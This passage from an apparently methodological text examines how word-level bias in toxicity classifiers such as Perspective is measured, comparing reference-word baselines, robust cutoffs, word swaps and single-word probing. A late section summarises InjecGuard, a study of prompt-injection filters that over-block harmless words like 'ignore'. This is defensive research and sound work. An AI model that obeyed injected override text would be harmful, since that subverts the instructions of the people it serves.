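Some of the reasons are unrelated to meaning. Antoniak and Mimno cite earlier findings that the measurements change with word frequency, and that names and pronouns can give different results for supposedly the same concept. In methods that pair each word on one list with a word on another, the order of the words can matter too. Shuffling the pairs of male and female words blurred the measured difference between them. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) cites their paper among the evidence that measures of social bias are brittle.

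These results apply only partly here. In the embedding studies, a short list of words defines the concept being measured, whereas the 742 reference words only supply a mean and a standard deviation. Replacing a few typical words would hardly change either figure, but changing the rule for choosing them might. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing alternative lists, which would take little work here. A researcher could build one reference set by frequency and another from passages that people judged civil, then report which words exceed the cutoff for both.

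The reference words are fairly common, while many of the tested words are rare or oddly written, which could affect their scores. The list of sub-error triggers includes "WITH" and "SHOW" in full capitals but not in lower case, although the lower-case forms may not have been in the sample. "With" has no offensive meaning, so the capitals are the likely reason, perhaps because people online use them for shouting. The list has a dozen entries in full capitals, not counting acronyms like "HIV". Fragments such as "litig" may score high because they hardly ever appeared in the classifier's training data. Comparison with the reference set cannot separate these effects from an association with abuse unless the set includes words that are just as rare and oddly written.

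### What five sentences leave out

Some templates can end up using the word instead of only mentioning it. With a pronoun or a name in the slot, "You didn't write ..." can become an ordinary reproach. In American English, "You didn't write her" normally means that you didn't send her a letter. This might contribute to the raised scores of "her" and "Hillary", but checking would require the scores for each template.

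Classifiers can also misclassify a clear mention. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4, an older language model, wrongly labelled 16% of harmless replies as hate speech or misinformation when it had failed to identify them as only mentioning the offending claim, compared with 5% when it had identified them correctly. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that newer hate speech models still misclassify tweets that quote or mention hate.

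Some systems depend so heavily on individual words that it hardly matters whether a sentence uses a word or only mentions it. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong et al., 2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. On some datasets it let through up to 94% of hateful messages, but it blocked all of them once the researchers added slurs. For a system like this, five sentences that mention a slur would predict fairly well what happens when someone uses it.

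A better classifier might give every template a low score because the word is only mentioned, yet still score "I am a gay man" too high, where the speaker uses the word. The method would then miss a bias that affects real people. Adding sentences that use the word would help, but this requires separate sets of sentences for nouns, adjectives, names and so on, each with its own reference words.

Averaging can also hide a score that is much higher than the rest. A word that scores 0.05 in four templates and 0.34 in the fifth averages 0.108, just under the cutoff. Its highest score is also below 0.5, so the method doesn't flag it. An average can also be dominated by one template. In the toxicity test by Seshadri and colleagues, one of the five templates supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences and so largely determined the overall result.

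They also reworded seven templates from a test of whether a sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text is, treats men and women differently. Of the 40 new versions, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine made a significant difference disappear, three made one appear, and one reversed its direction. But rewording does not always matter this much. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested how language models rate places and their residents, using four variants of the original instructions. GPT-6 Luna's ratings of people's intelligence stayed negatively correlated with infant mortality in every case but one, in which the scale was reversed and the model was given place names instead of coordinates. Nobody has published such a check for Hede and colleagues' five sentences.

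### Sturdier baselines

The mean and standard deviation are sensitive to extreme values. Leys, Klein and colleagues (2013) therefore recommend measuring spread by the median absolute deviation, or MAD. If *m* is the median template score of the reference words, then

MAD = median of |*T*(*r*) − *m*| over all reference words *r*

and a cutoff equivalent to two standard deviations is

*c* = *m* + 2 × 1.4826 × MAD

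The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal curve.

Suppose a reference set has nine words with template scores of 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.18. The mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.029, so the usual cutoff is 0.158. The median is 0.09 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, which gives a cutoff of 0.120. A tested word scoring 0.14 is below the first cutoff but above the second, because the single reference word at 0.18 inflates the standard deviation.

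If the standard deviation of the 742 reference scores is exactly 0.01 and one word scores 0.30, that word alone supplies more than half of the variance. Without it, the cutoff would drop from 0.110 to about 0.102. A cutoff based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is less sensitive to outliers, may therefore be lower and flag more words. It also needs unrounded scores, because the MAD becomes zero if more than half of the words share the same rounded value. *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers* (Leys, 2019) advises researchers to register whichever rule they prefer in advance, so that they cannot adjust it after seeing which words it flags.

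**Percentiles.** Another option drops the normal curve entirely and counts how many reference words score at least as high as the tested word. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a measure of this kind. For *n* reference words, and with high scores as the unusual ones, it is

*p*(*w*) = [1 + number of reference words with *T*(*r*) ≥ *T*(*w*)] / (*n* + 1)

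In the small example, one of the nine reference words scores at least 0.14, so *p* = 2/10 = 0.2. This is not convincing evidence, but nine reference words can never give a *p* below 0.1. With 742 words, the smallest possible *p* is 1/743, or about 0.0013.

**Matched references.** To separate rarity and spelling from meaning, each tested word can have its own reference group *R*(*w*), made up of words with a similar frequency, the same word class and the same capitalisation. The adjusted rise is

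*d*(*w*) = *T*(*w*) − median of *T*(*r*) over *R*(*w*)

Suppose "Juanita" scores 0.13, the general median is 0.09, and the median for other rare first names is 0.12. "Juanita" is 0.04 above the general median, but only 0.01 of that is specific to the name. The other 0.03 is common to rare first names and may itself be a bias. Comparing "Juanita" only with other rare first names would hide that 0.03, so both comparisons belong in the results.

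**Differences within each template.** For template *j*, let *μⱼ* be the average score of the reference words in that template. The word's rise there is *dⱼ*(*w*) = *sⱼ*(*w*) − *μⱼ*. Averaging the five rises merely gives *T*(*w*) − *μ* again, so the benefit comes from looking at them separately. Here are two more invented words:

| Template | Reference mean | fep | Rise | zav | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
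| We wrote WORD on the page. | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| They whispered WORD to themselves. | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| I erased the word WORD from the page. | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| You didn't write WORD. | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Did he say WORD? | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | 0.09 | 0.108 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The original rule flags only "zav", although "fep" has by far the largest single rise. The separate rises show that "zav" scores slightly high everywhere and that the large rise for "fep" occurs in questions.

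Five templates are too few to prove that a rise is consistent. If a coin toss decided whether each rise was positive or negative, all five would be positive for 1 word in 32, or about 81 of the 2,606. The 13,355 scored sentences are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the five scores for each word are all evidence about the same word. Treating them as independent is a mistake that Makin and Orban de Xivry call inflating the units of analysis.

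Resampling can show how much a result depends on particular words and sentences. A researcher draws 742 reference words and five templates at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and runs the whole procedure again. After a thousand rounds, the share in which a word exceeds the cutoff shows how secure its place on the list is. If the cutoff always stays 0.02 above the reference mean, "zav" exceeds it every time. "Fep" exceeds it only when the question template is drawn at least twice, which happens in about 26% of rounds. Resampling the same five templates cannot show how a word would score in a new one, so testing that requires writing more templates.

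### Testing thousands of words at once

Any rule that allows a small risk of a false alarm for each word will produce many false alarms over thousands of words. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a brain-imaging study that found significant activity in a dead salmon because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests.

The usual correction for long lists controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words. To do this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *p*-values of all *m* tested words from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share of false alarms, and flags the first *k* words. For example, suppose *q* is 5% and five words have *p*-values of 0.002, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure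 flags the first two words, whereas flagging every word below 0.05 would give four.

The *p*-values are not independent when every word is compared with the same reference set. If that set's scores happen to be low, all the tested words look more toxic than they should. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below *q* on average over many possible reference sets, but with one unlucky set, the share of false discoveries can be considerably higher than *q*.

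The size of the reference set also limits what the procedure can find. Removing the 742 reference words from the test leaves 1,864 words. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/743, and with *q* at 5% the limit stays below that value until *k* = 51, so the procedure would flag either at least 51 words or none. If Perspective had a false association with only ten words, the procedure would miss all ten, however high they scored. A larger reference set would solve this.

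None of these calculations can correct for a badly chosen reference set. The percentile formula assumes that an ordinary tested word is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the reference words. That is doubtful when the tested words were chosen because they seemed to raise a programme's score and the reference words came from low-scoring speech. A false discovery rate calculated from those groups would mean little, however exact it looked. To satisfy the assumption, a researcher could draw words at random from the transcripts, remove the offensive ones, and randomly split the rest into reference words and tested words.

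## Word swaps that use the original sentence as the baseline

A word swap test takes a sentence, usually one that somebody actually wrote, replaces one word and measures how much the toxicity score changes. The baseline is the original sentence's score, so the test needs no reference set and compares each new word only with the word it replaced.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, put the names of four singers into the sentence "I hate ___". The toxicity score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. Only the name changed, so the differences of up to 0.21 come from the names. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not name the toxicity model they tested, but Hede and colleagues identify it as Perspective.

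### Perturbation sensitivity analysis

Prabhakaran and colleagues then applied the idea to real comments from four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. They drew 1,000 comments from each source, all at most 50 words long and containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she", and balanced the sample between male and female pronouns. They replaced one pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial people, whom they chose by how often Wikipedia editors changed their pages. Starting from pronouns avoids a bias because comments that already name a celebrity tend to be about whatever that celebrity is known for.

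Let *f*(*x*) be the score of the original comment *x*, and *f*(*xₙ*) its score after the name *n* has replaced the pronoun. The score sensitivity of a name is its average score shift:

ScoreSens(*n*) = average over all comments *x* of [*f*(*xₙ*) − *f*(*x*)]

Two other measures describe how much the scores of a comment vary from name to name:

ScoreDev = average over *x* of the standard deviation of *f*(*xₙ*) across names

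ScoreRange = average over *x* of [highest *f*(*xₙ*) − lowest *f*(*xₙ*)]

The last measure, label distance, depends on a decision threshold. If *A* is the set of comments that reach the threshold before the swap and *Aₙ* the set that reach it afterwards, then

LabelDist = average over names of [1 − |*A* ∩ *Aₙ*| / |*A* ∪ *Aₙ*|]

Suppose 100 comments reach the threshold at first, and swapping in a name moves 10 of them below it and 10 others above it. The sets before and after the swap share 90 comments and contain 110 distinct comments in total, so the label distance is 1 − 90/110, or 0.18.

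| Source of comments | Score deviation | Score range |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | 0.022 | 0.107 |
| Facebook, public figures | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Reddit | 0.022 | 0.107 |
| Fitocracy | 0.022 | 0.103 |

When only the name changed, the scores of an average comment spanned a range of more than 0.10. The range grows with the number of names because each added name is another chance of an extreme score. The deviation is therefore better for comparing studies. In the Reddit comments, the average shift ran from almost −0.02 for one name to over 0.03 for another. Shifts were higher for the names of politicians and actors than for those of musicians and athletes.

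A shift of 0.03 is larger than the 0.02 gap between the reference mean and the flagging cutoff in Hede and colleagues' method. However, the pronouns are a doubtful baseline because "she" and "her" are sub-error triggers. When a name replaces "she", its score is compared with one that is probably already raised, so the shift will look too small. The name with a shift of −0.02 may be an ordinary name that replaced a pronoun with a raised score.

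The test also included no ordinary names, which might have produced much the same deviation. It therefore shows that the model's scores change with the name, but not that they change more for controversial people than for anyone else.

Some swaps should change the score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Hitler is very different from comparing him to Gandhi. They argue that averages over a collection of comments still indicate bias if the comments are varied enough.

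### Larger shifts in milder comments

For each comment, the researchers also averaged the absolute score shift over all names. This average had a correlation of −0.48 with the comment's original score, so names tended to shift the scores of mild comments more than those of toxic ones. At low scores, such shifts rarely change a label but still affect an average score.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found a similar pattern when they swapped identity words in texts scored by Perspective and four other commercial moderation services. The shifts were mostly larger in harmless texts than in hateful ones. The researchers suggest that scores have an upper limit, so a single word can add little when the rest of the sentence already scores close to 1.

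That can only be part of the explanation, because scores also have a lower limit. Many classifiers add up the evidence in a text and convert the total into a score with an S-shaped curve. On the usual curve, a word that raises a score from 0.50 to 0.62 would raise 0.95 only to 0.97 and 0.05 only to 0.08. Shifts would be largest for mid-range scores, so in a collection of mostly mild comments they would grow with the original score. But the correlation is negative, which suggests that a single word counts for more when the comment contains little other evidence. Jigsaw's rescaling of the scores may also contribute.

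The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold, and it stayed high even at high thresholds. This can happen even if toxic comments shift only slightly, because few comments reach a high threshold and a handful of changes can make up a large share of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues take the figures to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic could change their label. This estimate may be somewhat too high, since label distance also counts comments that become toxic. In the example above, the distance is 0.18, although only 10 of the 100 toxic comments lost their label.

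### Phrases for disability

Hutchinson and colleagues used the same procedure on 1,000 sentences from Reddit, replacing pronouns with 56 phrases for people with disabilities. They classed each phrase as recommended or non-recommended, following guidelines from three American organisations. Perspective's scores rose by an average of 0.007 for the recommended phrases and 0.057 for the others.

The larger figure is hard to interpret because some of those increases may be justified. The non-recommended phrases include "a cripple" and "a retarded person", which many readers would find insulting, but also "a person with sight problems". The increases for recommended phrases are better evidence of a false association, although their small average does not show the differences between types of disability.

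| Type of phrase | Shift, recommended | Shift, non-recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hearing | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mental health | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Mobility | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Cerebral palsy | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| No disability | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is a small control with two phrases, "a person without a disability" and "a normal person". Neither changed the average score, so replacing a pronoun with a longer phrase does not raise the score by itself. But two phrases are too few to show how much scores vary among ordinary phrases.

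The shifts are much larger in short, invented sentences. "I am a deaf person" scores 0.41 higher than "I am a tall person", whereas the recommended phrases for deafness raised the scores of the Reddit sentences by only 0.03. The other words in a real sentence probably dilute the effect. The shift also varies between short sentences. "Blind" adds 0.31 to the score of "I am a person", but only 0.15 to that of "I will fight for people". Mentioning mental illness adds 0.54 to the first and 0.40 to the second, which brings both above 0.5.

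The size of the rise also depends on the replaced word. "Deaf" raises the toxicity score by 0.41 if the baseline is "a tall person", but by only 0.36 if it is "a person".

### Swapping one identity for another

Some tests replace one identity word with another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They say that a classifier has counterfactual token fairness if no such swap changes its score by more than a chosen tolerance *ε*:

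|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *ε* for every comment *x* and every swapped version *x*′

To measure how much word swaps change a classifier's scores, the paper takes the absolute difference between the scores for a comment and a swapped version, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|, and averages it over all swapped versions of each comment and then over all comments. For the paper's classifier, this average gap was 0.140 on short, non-toxic comments from an internet forum.

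They concentrated on non-toxic comments because some swaps should change the score. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay", for example, removes a common insult. The gap was larger on toxic comments, at 0.241, probably because the identity word is sometimes what makes such a comment abusive. Names showed the opposite pattern, as did artificial sentences whose toxicity didn't depend on the identity they mentioned, where the gap was 0.180 for harmless sentences and 0.061 for toxic ones.

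Garg and colleagues also tried to close the gap. One method replaced every identity word on a list with the same placeholder, which reduced the gap to zero because swaps between those words could no longer affect the score. But "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier wrongly labelled both as toxic. The swap test can't detect this error because it compares the two sentences only with each other. Comparing them with "Some people are left-handed" probably would detect it.

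Another method penalised the classifier during training for scoring swapped versions differently from the original. This worked better, and both sentences scored 0.14. But it did little for identity words that the researchers had left out of the training list, where the gap on non-toxic comments only fell from 0.091 to 0.076.

*Lost in Moderation* uses the dominant group as the baseline. The researchers chose 34 words for marginalised groups and replaced each with a counterpart, such as "white" for "black". The scores in the following examples are averages across the five services.

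| Tested sentence | Score | Baseline sentence | Score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being Straight is fun | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Being Female is fun | 0.16 | Being Male is fun | 0.18 | −0.02 |

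"Black" and "LGBTQIA+" have the same score, but "Black" appears to be treated slightly too kindly when compared with "White", and "LGBTQIA+" too harshly when compared with "Straight", only because "White" scores higher than "Straight". "White" and "Christian" are also sub-error triggers in Hede and colleagues' list. Comparing "Muslim" with "Christian" fairly tests whether a classifier treats the two religions alike, but it does not show that both words score at least twice as high as "Male" in the same cheerful sentence.

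### How the two baselines can disagree

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) surveys 146 papers on bias and finds that many measures compare a group with a "background". The background can be the unchanged sentence, all the test examples, or a privileged group, and the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. A reference set of ordinary words is another possible background.

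A swap keeps the rest of the sentence the same, including its length, tone and subject. It also works on real text, whereas hardly anyone would say the sentences in the five news templates. But its result depends on the one word it replaces. A reference set can show whether a rise is unusual because it shows how much scores vary among ordinary words, but it needs a slot that any word can fill. You can replace a pronoun with "Obama" or "a deaf person", but not with "abysmal" or "savagely".

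Even a word that fits the grammar may not fit the meaning. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to rewrite whole comments instead. In a comment about Muslim women and headscarves, the model changed "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man" and "headscarves" to "yarmulkes". The new comment makes sense, but it would not if only "Muslim" had changed. However, any of the changed words could cause a difference in score, so this technique is better for testing a classifier than for finding the words responsible.

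The following example, with invented scores, shows how the two baselines can give opposite results for the same word. The tested word is "priest", and five other occupations serve as the reference set.

| Word in the slot | The ___ was late again. | That lazy ___ never called back. |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | 0.15 (woman) | 0.40 (plumber) |
| baker | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| driver | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| dentist | 0.10 | 0.40 |
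| tailor | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| clerk | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| **Reference mean** | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| **Reference standard deviation** | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| priest | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| **Shift from the original word** | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Rise above the reference mean** | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In the first sentence, the swap has no effect on the score, because "woman" scores just as high as "priest". Compared with the reference words, both are more than eight standard deviations above normal. In the second sentence, the swap raises the score by 0.05, but scores for ordinary occupations vary so much there that this is only 1.6 standard deviations, below a cutoff of two. The standard deviations are rough because there are only five reference words, but the difference between the sentences is clear.

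### Putting reference words through the same swaps

The table already combines the two baselines, because the reference words go into the same sentences as the tested word. For a tested word *w* and reference words *r*, the combined measure is

*D*(*w*) = average over all sentences *x* of [*f*(*x_w*) − average over *r* of *f*(*x_r*)]

Subtracting the average shift of the reference words from the shift of *w* cancels *f*(*x*), which is part of both, so the original word no longer matters. To set a cutoff, a researcher can calculate *D* for each reference word by comparing it with the other reference words, then flag any tested word whose *D* is more than two standard deviations above the mean of these values.

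Wang and Song (2026) come close to this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They tested four language models as hate speech classifiers on 421 templates, each filled in for seven groups, and compared the error rate for each group with the average for the other six in the same templates. Apparent differences in false alarms largely disappeared, because they had come from reclaimed slurs, which the full test collection contains only for some groups. Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

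Averaging over six groups makes the baseline less dependent on any one word. But all six are identity groups, so an effect they share with the tested group would cancel out. The test also counts wrong labels, so it cannot detect score changes too small to make a label wrong.

In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) replaced "disability" and "disabled" in Reddit and Twitter posts with other terms, including the common adjectives "good", "new", "great", "big" and "high". They scored the results with two versions of Detoxify, a classifier they call Toxic-BERT. With the original version, posts with everyday disability terms such as "deaf" and "autistic" averaged 0.48, compared with 0.07 for posts with the adjectives. With a later version named "unbiased", the averages were 0.25 and 0.04.

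They also inserted the terms into ten templates and compared the scores with those of the same sentences without them. In the "unbiased" version, the adjectives did not change the score on average, while the everyday disability terms raised it by 0.10. About half of that increase came from one of the five terms, "mentally handicapped", which raised the score by 0.253, while "blind" had almost no effect. Five adjectives are enough to show that the disability terms as a group score higher than ordinary words, but too few to measure how much ordinary words vary. At least one adjective also fits the templates poorly, since "I am a high student" suggests intoxication rather than height.

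The combined test could also help explain errors in real text. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that, among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the wrongly flagged texts says gay people are awesome and being straight "sucks". Either "gay" or "sucks" could have caused the high score. Replacing "gay" with a few dozen ordinary adjectives, and separately replacing "sucks" with ordinary verbs, would show how much each word contributes to the score.

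The main drawback is the number of requests. Putting 100 ordinary names into 1,000 comments takes 100,000 requests, or about 28 hours at Perspective's standard limit of one per second. Hede and colleagues' 13,355 template sentences would take less than four hours.

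## Finding suspect words from single-word inputs, training counts and explanations

Swapping words in real comments takes too many requests to cover a whole vocabulary, so it helps to start with a short list of suspects. Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, proposed two rules for making such a list automatically. One counts words in the classifier's training data, and the other scores each word on its own. Neither compares the suspects with a set of ordinary words. The researchers tried both rules on hate speech classifiers they had trained on 95,692 Wikipedia talk page comments and on 19,881 tweets.

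### Counting words in the training data

The first rule, called skewed occurrence across classes, looks for words that appear in more hateful texts than neutral ones. Let tf(*w*) be the number of times the word *w* occurs in the training data, df⁺(*w*) the number of hateful texts that contain it, and df⁻(*w*) the number of neutral texts that contain it. The word is a suspect if

tf(*w*) > *t* and df⁺(*w*) > df⁻(*w*)

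where *t* is a minimum count that keeps out rare words. The suspects are ranked by the total number of texts that contain them, and ties by the hateful share of those texts. Obvious insults also meet the rule, so Badjatiya and colleagues suggest removing them with a dictionary of abusive words.

As written, the rule doesn't adjust for how common hateful texts are overall. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, about 10% of all comments are toxic, but a word becomes a suspect only if more than 50% of the comments containing it are toxic. By the shares worked out earlier from their figures, "gay" (58%) would qualify. "Queer" (48%) and "homosexual" (38%) would not, although they were four to five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall. If most of the texts are hateful, almost any ordinary word qualifies, which probably explains why "my", "lol" and "yeah" are on the list for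 Twitter. Comparing each word's hateful share with that of the whole collection would avoid both problems. The log-odds ratio, another way to select candidate words, does something similar.

The top word on the Wikipedia list is "get", which is odd. If only a tenth of the comments were hateful, such a common word would be unlikely to appear in more hateful comments than neutral ones. The researchers may have adjusted the counts in a way that the formula leaves out.

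### Scoring one word at a time

The second rule needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on a commercial service. It is called skewed predicted class probability. Let *p*(*c*|*w*) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class *c* when the whole text is the single word *w*. Then

SPCPD(*w*) = highest *p*(*c*|*w*) over all classes *c* except the neutral one

and the word is a suspect if this value reaches a threshold, usually close to 0.5. With only two classes, hateful and neutral, SPCPD is simply the hate score of the one-word text. If "muslims" on its own scores 0.81, for example, it is a suspect.

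| Source of the list | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Training counts | get, youre, nerd, mom, yourself, kiss, basement, cant, donkey, urself, boi | lol, yo, my, ya, girl, wanna, gotta, dont, yall, yeah |
| Single-word scores | pissed, gotta, sexist, righteous, kitten, kidding, snake, wash, jew, dude | feelin, clap, lovin, gimme, goodnight, callin, tryin, screamin, cryin, doin |
| Made by hand | lesbian, gay, muslim, jewish, blind, elderly, canadian and other identity words | no list |

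These are only the top-ranked words from each rule, but none of the Wikipedia words is on the hand-made list from Dixon and colleagues. The closest is "jew". The two rules also share none of these words for either collection. Seven of the ten tweet words in the second row are verbs without their final "g", such as "tryin". This spelling reflects casual speech and several dialects, including African American English, and someone listing identity groups would be unlikely to think of such words.

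Badjatiya and colleagues also ran the second rule on Perspective, with a vocabulary of 400,000 words. They used the results to write harmless sentences, which they scored in August 2018. "Can you throw that garbage please" scored 0.74, and "that arab killed the plants" scored 0.87. "Garbage" was later among Hede and colleagues' error triggers, in different sentences. Some other examples are less convincing as mistakes. "Those guys are nerds" (0.83) may not be hate speech, but Perspective scores rudeness, and many people would find the sentence rude.

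Any single word might also score higher alone than in a sentence, because classifiers can be sensitive to length, as Dixon and colleagues' were. A comment that consists only of "donkey" is probably an insult, unlike "Did he say donkey?" The single-word test therefore measures something different from the five news templates, which only mention the word.

### Pinned bias and its three pins

To measure how biased a classifier is towards a list of suspects *T*, the paper introduces pinned bias. It is the average distance between the words' single-word scores *p*(*w*) and a fixed value *φ*, the pin:

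PB = average over all words *w* in *T* of |*p*(*w*) − *φ*|

The paper uses three pins:

- **Group mean:** *φ* is the average score of the suspects themselves, so the measure shows how much their scores differ from each other.
- **Symmetric:** *φ* is 0.5 for a classifier with two classes, so a score of 0.3 counts as much as a score of 0.7.
- **One-sided:** *φ* is the smaller of *p*(*w*) and 0.5, so only the part of a score above 0.5 counts.

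Suppose three harmless words score 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20. All three are far below 0.5, so the single-word rule flags none of them, even though the third scores more than three times as high as the others. Now suppose someone repairs the classifier and the third word's score drops to 0.05.

| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.05, 0.06, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.05 |
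| Words flagged at 0.5 | none | none |
| Pinned bias, group mean | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| Pinned bias, symmetric | 0.397 | 0.447 |
| Pinned bias, one-sided | 0 | 0 |

The one-sided measure does not detect the problem. The symmetric measure gives a worse score when the classifier improves, because it treats 0.5 as the ideal score for a harmless word.

The group mean does change with the repair and somewhat resembles the mean of a reference set, but it is calculated from the suspect words, so it rises with their scores. If the three words had scored 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, the measure would be a nearly perfect 0.007, even if ordinary words scored 0.05. The mean of a neutral reference set would stay at 0.05 whatever the suspects scored. With a reference standard deviation of 0.01, the two-standard-deviation rule would put the cutoff at 0.07, which flags only the third word in the first example and all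 three words in the second.

This happened with the Twitter classifier. For the suspects from the training counts, the symmetric and one-sided measures were both 0.437. They can only be equal if practically every word scored at least 0.5, so the average score must have been about 0.94. Yet the group-mean measure was just 0.017, because the suspects, which included "my" and "lol", all scored almost the same. Perhaps this classifier gave nearly any single word a score of about 0.94. Scoring a few hundred ordinary words would have shown whether it did.

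### Replacing the suspect words

Badjatiya and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by replacing the suspect words in the training data with something more general and retraining. The replacements included grammatical tags such as "noun", broader terms from the dictionary database WordNet, and similar words. The centroid embedding worked best overall. It is a placeholder whose word embedding is the average of those of the suspect word and its few nearest neighbours with the same part of speech.

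In the table below, accuracy is the chance that a hateful text scores higher than a neutral one. The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the paper's two bias measures pinned at 0.5, because the average score equals 0.5 + 2 × (one-sided bias) − (symmetric bias). Each figure is an average over ten training runs, and the arrows show the change from the original classifier to the one with centroid embeddings.

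| Suspect words | Accuracy | One-sided pinned bias | Implied average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, training counts | 0.955 → 0.958 | 0.437 → 0.000 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| Twitter, single-word scores | 0.958 → 0.960 | 0.255 → 0.044 | 0.76 → 0.53 |
| Wikipedia, made by hand | 0.957 → 0.955 | 0.014 → 0.000 | 0.41 → 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, training counts | 0.952 → 0.953 | 0.067 → 0.054 | 0.49 → 0.42 |
| Wikipedia, single-word scores | 0.956 → 0.957 | 0.051 → 0.000 | 0.39 → 0.31 |

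The replacement barely lowered accuracy. It helped little with the Wikipedia words from the training counts, where the best WordNet version reduced the one-sided bias to 0.033 but also lowered accuracy to 0.941.

In the strangest row, the one for the hand-made list, all three kinds of pinned bias fell. The group-mean version reached zero, so the identity words all ended up with the same score, about 0.45, which was higher than their previous average of 0.41. The bias had gone by the paper's measures, but "gay" and "muslim" on their own still scored just below the threshold. Without scores for ordinary words, it is again impossible to tell whether 0.45 is high for this classifier.

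The same problem weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that the original Wikipedia classifier was not biased towards the identity words. Badjatiya and colleagues infer this from the classifier's one-sided bias, which was lower for the hand-made list (0.014) than for the other two (0.067 and 0.051), but a word scoring 0.49 adds nothing to this measure. The comparison is also partly circular for the words chosen by their single-word scores, because pinned bias uses the same kind of score.

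### Later use on prompt filters

Li and Liu (2024) also used both ideas in *InjecGuard*, a study of filters that protect language models from prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the model's instructions. Such filters often block harmless requests that contain words like "ignore". To find more of these words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency separately in harmless requests and in attacks, then picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three human evaluators narrowed the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words.

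They also ran their own filter on each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary separately. No single token can be an attack, so every alarm was false. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the tokens that caused alarms, added them to the training data and retrained the filter. Its accuracy rose from 64% to 87% on the 339 sentences and from 76% to 77% on real attacks. So single-word probing can find words that matter in whole sentences, at least when their effect is strong enough to cause an alarm.

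*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran newer filters on the same sentences. One filter, Granite, had a false alarm rate that rose from 1.8% with one suspect word to 10.6% with three. Two others, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, gave no false alarms. The sentences differ in more than the number of suspect words, but Granite's result fits Hede and colleagues' expectation that several mildly suspicious words can together push a text over the threshold.

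### Explaining individual predictions

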